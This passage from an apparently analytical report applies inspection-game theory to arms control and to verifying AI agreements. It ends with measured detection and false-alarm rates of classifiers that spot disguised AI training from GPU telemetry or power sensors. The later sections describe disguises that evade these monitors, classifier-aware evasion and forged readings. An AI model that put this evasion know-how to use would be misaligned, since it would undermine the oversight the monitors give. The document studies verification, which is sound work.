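When visits are visible, missed violations have the same effect as a smaller penalty. In the running example, an inspection that detects 80 percent of violations leaves the violator with an average payoff of 2 instead of 0. The violator then loses 4 compared with compliance, the same amount it gains from an undetected violation, so R falls from 1.5 to 1, its value in Dresher's original game. With two periods and one inspection, the inspector inspects first with probability 1/3 instead of 2/7, and the inspectee expects a payoff of 7.3 instead of 7.1.

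Avenhaus and Krieger found that the solution changes abruptly when detection becomes too weak. In the example, this happens when p_D falls below 40 percent. The inspectee then does better by violating than by complying, even in a period with an inspection, so it is certain to violate at some point. It is equally likely to choose any period for the violation, and spreading inspections evenly is an optimal strategy for the inspector.

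False alarms also change the best timing of inspections. Suppose there are two windows and one hidden inspection, with p_D = 0.9 and p_F = 0.1. The inspector chooses the first window with probability q and the second otherwise. A false alarm lowers the inspectee's payoff by 8, so the expected payoff from compliance is again 5.2. Violating in the first window gives an expected payoff of 10 − 9q. Violating in the second gives 9.2 if the inspection has already happened and 1 if it has not, for an average of 1 + 8.2q.

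To make both violations worse than compliance, the inspector would need q to be at least 0.53 and at most 0.51, which is impossible. Without false alarms, any q between 0.44 and 0.56 would deter both.

An inspectee that waits to violate risks a false alarm before it has gained anything, so a late violation is less attractive than an early one. An inspector that cannot deter a violation should therefore inspect early windows more often. With these error rates, the probability of inspection falls by about 9 percent from each window to the next.

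This calculation assumes that false alarms stop once a violation has taken place. Avenhaus and Krieger show how sensitive the result is to that assumption. If the inspector keeps to its schedule after an undetected violation, and its false alarms still hurt the violator, it should inspect every window with the same probability. Inspections deter a violation when

m/n > (V − C) / (p_D(V − D) − p_F(C − F)).

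With p_D = 0.9 and p_F = 0.1, the inspector must inspect 49 percent of the windows, so one inspection in two windows is now just enough. If the inspector checks every window, m/n is 1 and the formula becomes the original deterrence condition. A system with p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1 only narrowly satisfies that condition, so the inspector must use it in 95 percent of the windows.

False alarms and missed violations are harder to analyse when the inspectee can count visits. Avenhaus and Krieger report that Rinderle studied this case in 1996, assuming that false alarms continue after a violation. If a single inspection fails the deterrence condition, counting visits gives the inspectee no advantage, because it would violate whatever it saw. When false alarms stop after a violation, Avenhaus and Krieger have a full solution only for one inspection. With two inspections in three periods, the solution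 splits into several cases, and they consider a general formula unattainable. An inspector with a realistic schedule would have to compute its plan numerically.

### Errors over repeated tests

False alarms accumulate over repeated tests, as in the monitoring of nuclear explosions. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tests is

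1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

If every alarm leads to an accusation, deterrence in the running example requires a detection probability of 91 percent over the whole series. The average payoff from compliance would be only 0.9, so a state with a payoff of 3 without a treaty would refuse to join. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10 percent, the inspector would have to lower the chance per test to about 1 in 950.

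The inspector could also require more than one alarm before accusing anyone. Suppose that a violation lasts through all 100 tests and raises the chance of an alarm in each test from 1 to 5 percent. If the inspector waits for three alarms, it accuses an innocent party 8 percent of the time and a violator 88 percent of the time. Deterrence then requires only a 46 percent chance of detection. But this rule gives almost no protection against a violation that affects only one or two tests.

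Detection also accumulates if the errors are independent. Three tests that each detect 43 percent of violations together detect

1 − 0.57³ = 81 percent.

However, if a violator's concealment defeats either all three tests or none of them, the total stays at 43 percent. This could happen if the inspector runs the same program three times on data that the violator has altered in the same way.

This difference can determine whether the tests deter violations. Suppose each of the three tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent because they come from ordinary noise. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 14 percent, and deterrence requires a 51 percent chance of detection. If the tests also detect violations independently, their combined chance of detection is comfortably above that threshold. But if one method of concealment defeats all three,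 the extra tests add false alarms without improving detection.

An average detection rate can mask such a correlation. Suppose that half of the violations in a trial are careless and each test detects 80 percent of them, while the other half are well hidden and each test detects 6 percent. The average is 43 percent. Three tests detect 99 percent of the careless violations but only 17 percent of the hidden ones, or 58 percent on average. A violator that knows how to hide a violation faces a 17 percent chance of detection. An inspector that plans to repeat a test should measure how often several tests miss the same well-hidden violation, and choose tests that rely on different kinds of evidence.

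### Dividing effort among sites

An inspector responsible for several sites has to make a violation unprofitable at each of them. Suppose that an inspection team's chance of detecting a violation at a site is proportional to the time it spends there, that a full year makes detection certain, and that there are no false alarms. The three sites in the table differ only in what a violation there is worth.

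| Site | V | p_D needed | Team time needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | 4.8 months |
| B | 14 | 57% | 6.9 months |
| C | 8 | 25% | 3.0 months |

Deterring violations at every site takes at least 14.7 months of effort, the sum of the last column, so one team is not enough. If a compliant inspectee also faced a 10 percent chance of a false alarm at each site, the total would rise to 17.5 months.

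Requiring equal attention for all sites would increase the minimum from 14.7 to 20.6 months, because sites A and C would get as much time as B needs. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, likewise conclude that predetermined constraints on how to distribute effort can be very inefficient. They study an inspector with limited resources and two inspectees, with the IAEA's work under the NPT in mind.

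If the inspector has only one team, its best plan depends on who controls the sites. A single state that owns all three will violate wherever it expects the highest payoff. The inspector minimizes that payoff by spending 3.9 months at A, 6.2 at B and 1.9 at C. A violation is then worth 6.7 at every site, which is still more than compliance, so the state is not deterred. If the sites belong to three separate states, the team can deter the owners of A and B with 11.7 months and leave C almost uninspected. Which site it should leave depends on how much harm a violation there would do.

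Such a plan requires the inspector to estimate how much each state would gain from cheating (V). An international agency may find it awkward to tell one state that it deserves more inspections than another. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses a game with many states to distribute inspections by a formal, quantified method, in keeping with the objectivity that the NPT originally stressed. A formula makes the agency's reasoning explicit and applies the same rule to every state, but the estimates of V it uses remain political judgments.

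The chance of detecting a violation is often not proportional to inspection effort. If each extra day of an inspection adds less to that chance than the day before, the detection curve is concave. If a team can achieve little until it reaches a certain size, each addition to the team adds more than the last, and the curve is convex. Avenhaus and Kilgour show that an inspector with two inspectees should spread its effort over both when the curve is concave, and concentrate it on one, chosen at random, when the curve is convex.

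Suppose full effort at one site detects 90 percent of violations, and the inspector has resources for one full effort or two half efforts.

| Detection with half effort | p_D at each site if the inspector splits its effort | p_D at each site if it picks one site at random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (concave) | 60% | 45% |
| 20% (convex) | 20% | 45% |

With V = 10 and no false alarms, both plans deter in the concave case, but splitting leaves a larger margin. In the convex case, only the random choice exceeds the required 40 percent. As with a random choice between tests, the inspector has to keep its choice of site secret until the inspectees can no longer react.

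The same approach extends to many states with several facilities each. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes Hohzaki's solution, which first finds, for any given budget within one state, the assignment of staff to facilities that leaves the fewest violations undetected. It then divides the total budget among the states.

Place and timing also affect each other. Avenhaus and Krieger (2013), in *Distributing inspections in space and time*, consider several identical facilities that an inspector checks at the beginning and end of a period, with interim visits to shorten the time to detection. With two facilities and one visible interim visit during the year, the inspector should choose the facility at random and visit at the end of April. A violation that starts in January then has an even chance of going undetected for four months or twelve, an average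 of eight. One that starts just after the visit also goes undetected for eight months. With only one facility, the best date is mid-year and the delay is six months.

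## Making sure that alarms lead to a response

The deterrence condition assumes that every alarm leads to a response that leaves the inspectee worse off. In practice, a government has to interpret the evidence, accuse the other side and impose a penalty, and it may find it easier to do nothing. If an alarm without a response changes nobody's payoff, ignoring some alarms weakens deterrence as much as leaving the same share of windows uninspected. In the running example (V = 10, C = 6, D = 0, F = −2), an inspector with p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1 then has to respond to more than 95 percent of its alarms to deter a violation.

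### The temptation to skip inspections

The same problem arises earlier, when the inspector decides whether to inspect. Suppose that inspections find every violation and never cause a false alarm. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. An undetected violation lowers it by 10, and a detected one lowers it by 4 in addition to the 1 for the inspection. Both sides choose at the same time. The table gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second.

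| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 6 | −5, 0 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 6 | −10, 10 |

As with the Munich ticket checks, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides choose at random. If the inspector inspects with probability x, the inspectee gets 10(1 − x) on average from a violation and 6 from compliance. These are equal at x = 0.4. If the inspectee violates with probability q, the inspector's expected loss is 1 + 4q if it inspects and 10q if it doesn't. These are equal at q = 1/6. In equilibrium, the inspector therefore inspects 40 percent of the time, the inspectee violates one time in six, and the inspector's expected loss is 1.67.

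Suppose that the inspector can bind itself to inspect 41 percent of the time. A violation then brings the inspectee 5.9, which is less than it gets by complying, so it complies, and the inspector loses only 0.41. The inspector inspects about as often as before, but the violations stop.

The inspector will find it hard to keep to the plan. Once the inspectee complies, every inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so an inspector that is free to reconsider will skip it. An inspectee that expects this will go back to cheating one time in six.

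### Harsher penalties and the frequency of cheating

If a harsher response lowers D from 0 to −10, a violation brings the inspectee 10 − 20x, which equals 6 at x = 0.2, so the inspector inspects half as often as before. The inspectee still cheats one time in six, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs, and the inspector still loses 1.67. The harsher penalty does help under a binding plan. Inspecting slightly more than 20 percent of the time then stops the cheating, and the inspector's loss falls to about 0.2.

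Tsebelis (1989) made this argument in general form in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to stay at home needs only the probability of rain, because the weather does not react to the decision. A driver deciding whether to speed must also consider how the police will react. Tsebelis calls treating the second problem like the first the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". In a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, changing one player's payoffs alters the other player's behavior. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) applies the argument to criminals and the police.

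This contradicts the economist Gary Becker's well-known 1968 conclusion that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with the minimum effort at detection. According to Spengler, who uses inspection games to study corruption, Tsebelis showed that Becker's result holds only when the chance of detection does not depend on what the offender does. A treaty can meet this condition by fixing the frequency of inspections. At a fixed frequency of 30 percent, a violation is worth 7 to the inspectee if D is 0, so it cheats. If D is −10, a violation is worth 4 and the inspectee complies. Penalties therefore reduce cheating if the inspector cannot respond to them by inspecting less.

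Another objection is that a penalty usually changes the inspector's payoffs too. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), which deals with tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs are not independent. In the Munich ticket checks, for example, the fine is income for the transport company, so doubling it from 60 to 120 euros would halve the share of passengers who ride without a ticket, from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, as well as the frequency of checks.

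Under an arms-control treaty, the connection probably works in the opposite direction, because sanctions and military measures are expensive for the country that imposes them. Suppose the harsher response raises the inspector's loss from 4 to 6 when it detects a violation. The inspectee then cheats one time in four instead of one in six, since the inspector has less to gain from catching it. If the loss rises above 9, the inspector prefers not to find out about violations, so it never inspects and the inspectee always cheats.

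In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) split the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components and rebuilt them using empirical studies of crime. In the revised game, the severity of punishment may affect how often people offend.

Tsebelis's result is correct for the game it describes, but it assumes that the inspector can freely cut back its inspections and loses nothing by imposing the penalty. Even where both assumptions hold, a treaty can reduce cheating by making inspections cheaper. Halving their cost from 1 to 0.5 halves the rate of cheating to one in twelve, and the inspector still inspects 40 percent of the time.

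### Inspector leadership

Maschler proposed inspector leadership in the 1960s as a way to bind the inspector to its random plan. The inspector could let a roulette wheel or a similar device decide whether to inspect, so that the inspectee can verify the probability. Von Stengel points out that only the inspector can lead, because an inspectee that has promised to obey a treaty cannot announce a plan to violate it.

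In the example, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and cheating when the probability is exactly 40 percent. Maschler assumed that it would then comply, since this helps the inspector and leaves the inspectee no worse off. The assumption matters little, because the inspector can always raise the probability slightly.

Leadership also helps when the inspectee can count visits. Suppose there are two periods and one visible inspection, and ignore the cost of the inspection, which the treaty already covers. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 2/7, with or without commitment. Without commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 5/8, and the inspector's expected loss is 6.25. With commitment, the inspectee violates only after the inspector has used the visit in the first period, so the expected loss falls to 10 × 2/7, or about 2.9.

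Under this plan the inspector never catches anyone, because violations occur only after the last visit. An agency that judged its inspectors by how many violations they found would see no value in this plan, even though it is the better one.

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour applied the same idea to the decision to accuse. In their "inducement strategy", the inspector announces how often it will accuse after each kind of evidence, choosing probabilities that make the inspectee prefer to comply. With p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1, the inspector could promise to accuse after at least 96 percent of alarms and never without one.

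O'Neill objects that such a promise may not be credible. If the promise works, the inspectee complies and every alarm is false. The inspector then has to accuse a state it believes is innocent, although it would do better to stay silent and preserve the treaty. A sensible government would not do this unless some mechanism forced it to keep its word, and O'Neill prefers not to assume that one exists.

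The inspector does worse if it cannot commit itself to responding to alarms. Suppose again that it values accepted compliance at 1, a false accusation at 0.7, a detected violation at 0.3 and a missed violation at 0. With these values, accusing after an alarm is worthwhile only if the inspectee is more likely guilty than innocent. With p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1, an alarm is five times as likely after a violation as under compliance, so the probability of guilt reaches 50 percent only if the inspectee cheats at least one time in six. In equilibrium it cheats exactly that often, the inspector responds to about 95 percent of its alarms, and the inspector's expected payoff is 0.83. If the inspector could commit itself to responding to every alarm, the inspectee would comply and the inspector's expected payoff would be 0.97.

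An inspector's distrust of its partner can partly replace a commitment to respond to alarms. If the inspector sees at least a one-in-six chance that its partner is a "certain violator" in Weissenberger's sense, it is willing to respond to every alarm. A partner that can be deterred will comply if it knows this. If the inspector trusts its partner more than this, its threat to respond is less believable.

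### Better instruments and less convincing alarms

One of the paradoxes Wittman found is that countries will use better verification technology less often. The inspection game above has this property too. If an inspection finds a violation with probability p_D and there are no false alarms, the inspectee is indifferent when the inspector inspects with probability 0.4/p_D, and the inspector is indifferent when the inspectee cheats with probability 1/(6p_D).

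| p_D of an inspection | Frequency of inspections | Frequency of cheating | Inspector's loss without commitment | Inspector's loss with a binding plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 33% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 21% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 40% | 17% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Unlike a harsher penalty, better inspections reduce cheating here even without commitment. Each inspection is more useful to the inspector, so less cheating is enough to keep the inspector inspecting.

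But if cheating becomes rarer, an alarm may also become less convincing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an inspectee is guilty after an alarm:

P(guilty after an alarm) = q p_D / (q p_D + (1 − q) p_F),

where q is the probability of cheating before the inspector sees any evidence. With p_D = 0.5 and p_F = 0.1, an official who starts with a 50 percent suspicion is 83 percent sure of guilt after an alarm. A colleague who starts at 5 percent ends at 21 percent. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, yet only the first would favor an accusation.

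O'Neill used this rule to argue against a demand by the Reagan administration. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), said the United States would seek verification provisions that kept ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill argued that the inspector's certainty is the wrong goal, because a better verification system can leave the inspector less certain when an alarm occurs.

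In O'Neill's example, the inspector does not know exactly how much the inspectee would gain from successful cheating, and accuses only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The table compares two monitoring systems.

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| p_D | 30% | 76% |
| p_F | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of guilt after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
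| Probability of guilt without an alarm | 50% | 3% |

Out of 1,000 cases under the original system, 533 are violations, which cause 160 alarms, and 467 are cases of compliance, which cause 93. So 63 percent of alarms are correct. Out of 1,000 cases under the improved system, only 116 are violations. They cause 88 alarms, and the 884 cases of compliance also cause 88. Each alarm is now much stronger evidence of a violation, but the inspectee has so little reason to cheat that an alarm is as likely to be false as correct.

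The inspector then gains as much from staying silent as from making an accusation. In equilibrium, it accuses after 62 percent of alarms. With the original system, it accuses after every alarm and occasionally without one. The improved system still raises the probability that a violator is accused from 32 to 47 percent. The inspector prefers the improved system, even though it is harder to decide what to do after an alarm.

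A better detection system can even lead to more cheating. In O'Neill's example, a new system raises p_D only from 44 to 46 percent but cuts p_F from 20 to 10 percent, and the equilibrium probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. The inspector uses the improvement mainly to make fewer false accusations, and its chance of accusing a violator falls slightly, from 46.7 to 46.2 percent. Both governments still prefer the new system. Adding a right to drill for radioactivity after a suspicious seismic signal could also increase cheating, because drilling would clear nearly every innocent state but might miss some explosions.

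Knowing that a violation would be difficult also affects how the inspector should read the evidence. In O'Neill's model, when cheating is known to have become harder, it becomes less likely, and the inspector should demand more evidence before accusing. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion, and some commentators doubted that anyone would choose such rough seas for a test. The model supports their doubts, unless the violator chose rough seas because a test there would seem implausible. The model leaves out that possibility.

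Disputes about evidence can delay even a government that wants to respond. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control, answered each point. O'Neill counts six disagreements mainly about facts, such as the yields of underground tests, and two mainly about treaty wording. The administration and the association agreed that a radar station at Krasnoyarsk was a violation. Clearer treaty language might have settled some of the other disputes, but no system could have removed all doubt about the facts.

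### Improvements in detection that weaken deterrence

It can be hard to tell whether a cyberattack has happened and who carried it out. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It may react to a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong party.

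Attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in a cyberattack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already under suspicion for earlier attacks.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if its ability to identify attackers is independent of its ability to detect attacks. But the defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to retaliate against the culprit. Such an attack can look like someone else's work, which weakens the evidence when that other party is guilty.

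For the same reason, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the new signals are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one kind of signal unmistakably indicates a Saudi attack. Given an opportunity, Israel attacks 80 percent of the time and Saudi Arabia 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look like Saudi ones. Iran is no longer confident enough to retaliate after the signal that used to indicate a Saudi attack, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. These additional attacks make the signal that had pointed to Israel less reliable, so Iran stops retaliating after that one as well. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack at every opportunity.

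The other way in which better information can backfire is more relevant to treaties, because it can occur with a single attacker and a treaty usually names the party under inspection. Suppose the attacker gains 1/3 from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender wants to retaliate only if an attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. An attack causes a warning 75 percent of the time, and a warning also occurs in 25 percent of periods without an attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of warnings.

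The defender then discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks. It always retaliates when it finds the code. But a warning without the code is now weaker evidence, because an attack produces one only 50 percent of the time instead of 75, while false alarms are just as common. If the attacker still attacked in a quarter of periods, a warning without the code would be correct only 40 percent of the time, and the defender would ignore it. The attacker would then face retaliation after only a quarter of its attacks, too few to deter it. It therefore attacks more often, in 33 percent of periods instead of 25, which makes a warning without the code correct half of the time again.

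An inspector could face the same problem if it added a test that sometimes produced proof of a violation. Other governments might come to expect proof, and hesitate to act on the kind of evidence they used to accept.

In this example, the extra information does harm if the defender decides how to respond after seeing it, but helps if the defender can commit to a response in advance. Before the discovery, the defender could stop all attacks by promising to retaliate after slightly more than two-thirds of warnings. Afterwards, it needs to promise retaliation whenever it finds the code and after slightly more than a third of the other warnings. Nobody attacks under either promise, so all retaliation is mistaken, and the discovery halves it.

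False alarms and missed attacks in the model have close equivalents in inspection, and Baliga and colleagues present the example with one attacker as a new result for inspection games. But in the model, retaliation harms the guilty and the innocent equally, whereas an inquiry under a treaty may clear an innocent state before it suffers much. The model also assumes that a defender that is certain of the attacker's guilt wants to retaliate. A treaty party may prefer to overlook even a proven violation, because a response would be expensive or would end an agreement it still values. The model therefore shows how uncertainty can prevent a response, but it leaves out the reluctance to punish that made harsher penalties counterproductive in the inspection game.

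Misidentification could also occur under an agreement on AI if inspectors found a data centre without a clear owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

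### Binding the response in advance

Baliga and colleagues also calculate the best plan for a defender that can commit to it in advance. Under this plan, each attacker attacks less often than without commitment, or equally often. The defender retaliates more after some signals but may retaliate less after others. When attacks are rarer, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, and retaliating after it does more harm for each attack prevented. Promising to respond more harshly to every alarm is therefore not always best. With several possible violators, the defender should direct its threats at those whose behavior is easiest to change, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

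Deterrence also depends on which penalties are available. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence, because the defender uses it only when it wants to. Adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender that is unsure who is guilty may use it instead of a stronger one. Under a treaty, a formal protest could also weaken deterrence if it replaced sanctions. If a caught violator then kept most of its gain, detection would have to be nearly certain to deter it. A mild option might still help if governments would otherwise do nothing.

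Governments have some ways to commit themselves to responding. A military can publish a doctrine and penalize commanders who depart from it, or give commanders authority to respond without asking civilian leaders. Baliga and colleagues report that the United States has delegated many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command. Delegation makes a response more likely, but it removes a chance to stop a response to a false alarm.

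Proposals for AI agreements focus more on detection than on such commitments. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's rules, the institution that resolves disputes and penalizes violations, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. They analyze only the technical mechanisms. Gan's model of a pause in AI development includes a separate test of whether the response is credible.

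Some technical mechanisms could also serve as commitments. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill-switches for AI chips. In the monitoring regime they consider sufficient, operators power off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and can shut down a whole facility as a last resort. If the parties agreed to this in advance, an alarm could stop the suspicious work before governments decided whether anyone was guilty. This would lower the value of a violation and leave less room for political hesitation. But it would interrupt permitted work after every false alarm, so the parties would need a quick way to restore power to compliant users.

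A kill-switch works only on chips that inspectors already monitor. If inspectors find a hidden data centre, governments still have to decide whether to act, and whether the inspectee builds one depends on what it expects them to decide.

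## Error rates measured for AI workload classifiers

Most early tests of workload classifiers involved operators that were not disguising their workloads. In 2026, several research teams also tested classifiers against disguised training, and their results can be compared with the p_D and p_F of the inspection-game models. These results come from single chips, single servers and a simulation.

### Readings from the chip itself

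Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from nine readings that recent Nvidia chips already report: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They collected the readings once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip. The readings reveal nothing about the code, the data or the model.

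The team made 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI work. The hardware ranged from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre GPUs. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier is a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees built from labelled examples. It divides the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 quantities for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. These patterns over time are necessary because a simpler measure, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, fails to separate training from other work. In a separate test, 35 percent of 286 set-ups that were not training had a ratio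 typical of training.

For each window, the classifier gives a probability that the chip is training a model, and the inspector sets the alarm threshold. In runs not used to build the classifier, 98.2 percent of its judgments were correct. It flagged 98.9 percent of training windows and 3.06 percent of windows of permitted work. It also classified more than 99 percent of ordinary work correctly on a GPU model that was not in its examples.

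### Five rounds of disguise and detection

Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides of the inspection game. In each of five rounds, they devised disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how well the disguises worked, and retrained the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would handle an unforeseen disguise, they left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the missing one.

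| Round | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected when only that family was left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows the round 4 classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In every round, some new disguises got past the existing classifier. Once it had examples of a disguise, it detected all further runs disguised the same way. Examples of some disguises also helped it detect others.

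Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the detector has a structural advantage. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as merely processing it, and computation uses energy. An evader can spread this energy use over time or train less, but it cannot train without using energy. Hiding should therefore slow the training down, though a determined state may still accept the delay.

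### Which figure is the detection probability

The study's figures answer different questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of all windows does the classifier judge correctly? | 98.2% |
| What share of permitted windows does it flag? | 3.06% |
| How much training does it detect under an unforeseen disguise, on average? | 95.2% |
| How much under the most successful of those disguises? | 59.1% |
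| How much under an unforeseen disguise that uses several GPUs? | At least 99.6% |
| How much if the evader knew an earlier version of the classifier? | 43–87% |
| How much if the evader knew the version in use? | 6–100% |

Overall accuracy combines the detection and false-alarm rates, weighted by how much of the test data is training. About 62 percent of the runs in this study were training. In a data centre where only 1 percent of windows were training, a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate with a p_D of zero.

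By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are correct also depends on what share of windows are training. Of the flags in the study, 97 percent were correct, but that would fall to about 25 percent if only 1 percent of windows were training.

The 95.2 percent figure is closer to p_D because it covers only disguised training. It gives equal weight to 18 families of disguise and excludes the two designed with knowledge of the classifier. It would be the right p_D for a violator that picked one of those 18 families at random. But Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier, so a violator can test disguises on a copy before using one. It would then prefer the family with 59.1 percent detection to one with 100 percent, unless the less detectable disguise made training much slower or more expensive.

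The deterrence condition depends on p_D for the violator's best disguise, which the study cannot identify because it does not estimate the cost of each disguise. The 59.1 percent figure is also not a lower limit, since other evaders may find a better disguise. The team used only a standard AI programming framework and did not test evaders that write their own low-level code for the chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, mistakenly cite 98.2 percent as the average for disguises left out of training. The average over all 20 families was 92.2 percent.

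### False alarms and test conditions

The deterrence condition also depends on the false-alarm probability of the same classifier at the same threshold. Rahman and Tajdari do not report one for each disguised test. Every run in those tests was a training run, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Each test also used a newly trained classifier, whose false-alarm rate may differ from the 3.06 percent measured for another classifier. Combining 59.1 percent detection with 3.06 percent false alarms would therefore describe an operating point that nobody has measured.

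The false-alarm rate also applies to each 30-second window. A day has 2,880 of these windows, so a chip doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 flags a day. An inspector would need a rule for combining windows before accusing anyone, and that rule would change both error rates.

Real data centres also do a wider range of permitted work than the study covered. Rahman and Tajdari mention gaps such as services that answer many users at once and large data-processing jobs. Permitted work that is unfamiliar to the classifier could cause more false alarms.

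The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. None used more than eight GPUs, whereas developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team expects large-scale training to be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange so much data. The multi-GPU results support this, but only within a single server.

Rahman and Tajdari designed both the disguises and the classifier. This let them complete five rounds quickly, but a state's engineers would have more time, more money and different ideas. The two researchers have invited others to attack the classifier, and a successful attack by an outside team would be more informative about p_D than another round of their own.

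All the results depend on the readings being genuine. The operator's own software normally collects them, so an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a working system would need: a way of reading the chip that the operator cannot alter, a signed channel to the inspector, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. They also compared the chip's reported power with a meter at the wall socket for 49 workloads. The two agreed fairly well for ordinary work, which supports the accuracy of genuine readings but does not rule out forgery.

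Measuring power at the wall did have an advantage in the comparison. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work harder, and the GPU's readings did not include the extra power this drew.

### An evader that knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario", in which a developer has infiltrated the inspecting agency and stolen the classifier. On this view, the round's low detection rates are a worst case, because the inspector can normally keep the classifier secret.

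However, rival states that sign an agreement may normally know how the classifier works. A government that could face sanctions because of the classifier's output will want to examine it before signing, to check that it does not leak secrets and treats both sides alike. If the treaty gives each party a copy, no party needs to spy to learn how it works.

This objection seems right for treaties. It applies less to a cloud company that monitors its own customers, the other situation Rahman and Tajdari consider, because the company doesn't have to show customers how it detects violations.

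If the objection is right, even 43 percent may be too optimistic. The evader in round 5 had studied the classifier from round 4. The 43 and 87 percent figures are averages for two families of disguise, tested after the team had retrained the classifier on other disguises, so they describe an inspector that has updated its program since the evader last saw it. Detection was as low as 6 percent with the version the evader had studied. A treaty that required both parties to approve every update would leave the inspector in this weaker position.

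Rahman and Tajdari reply that such attacks become much less effective once the classifier has been trained on a few of them. Detection did rise sharply after retraining, but two families are little evidence for a general rule. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds to find out whether an informed evader can always win, and how much training speed it would lose. The parties could also publish several tests and let the inspector choose among them secretly and at random.

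### Measurements from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid forged readings by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of a GPU. The inspector owns the sensor, so the operator can change the signal only by changing what the chip does. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy for language models it had not been trained on.

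They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving it out of the examples the classifier learned from. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. The fourth resembles the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43 percent of the time, so the faster sensor reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

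An additional rule raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 percent. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so the result does not show how well the system would detect one they had not anticipated. The disguises made training 28 to 69 percent slower than ordinary full training, which would lower both V and D.

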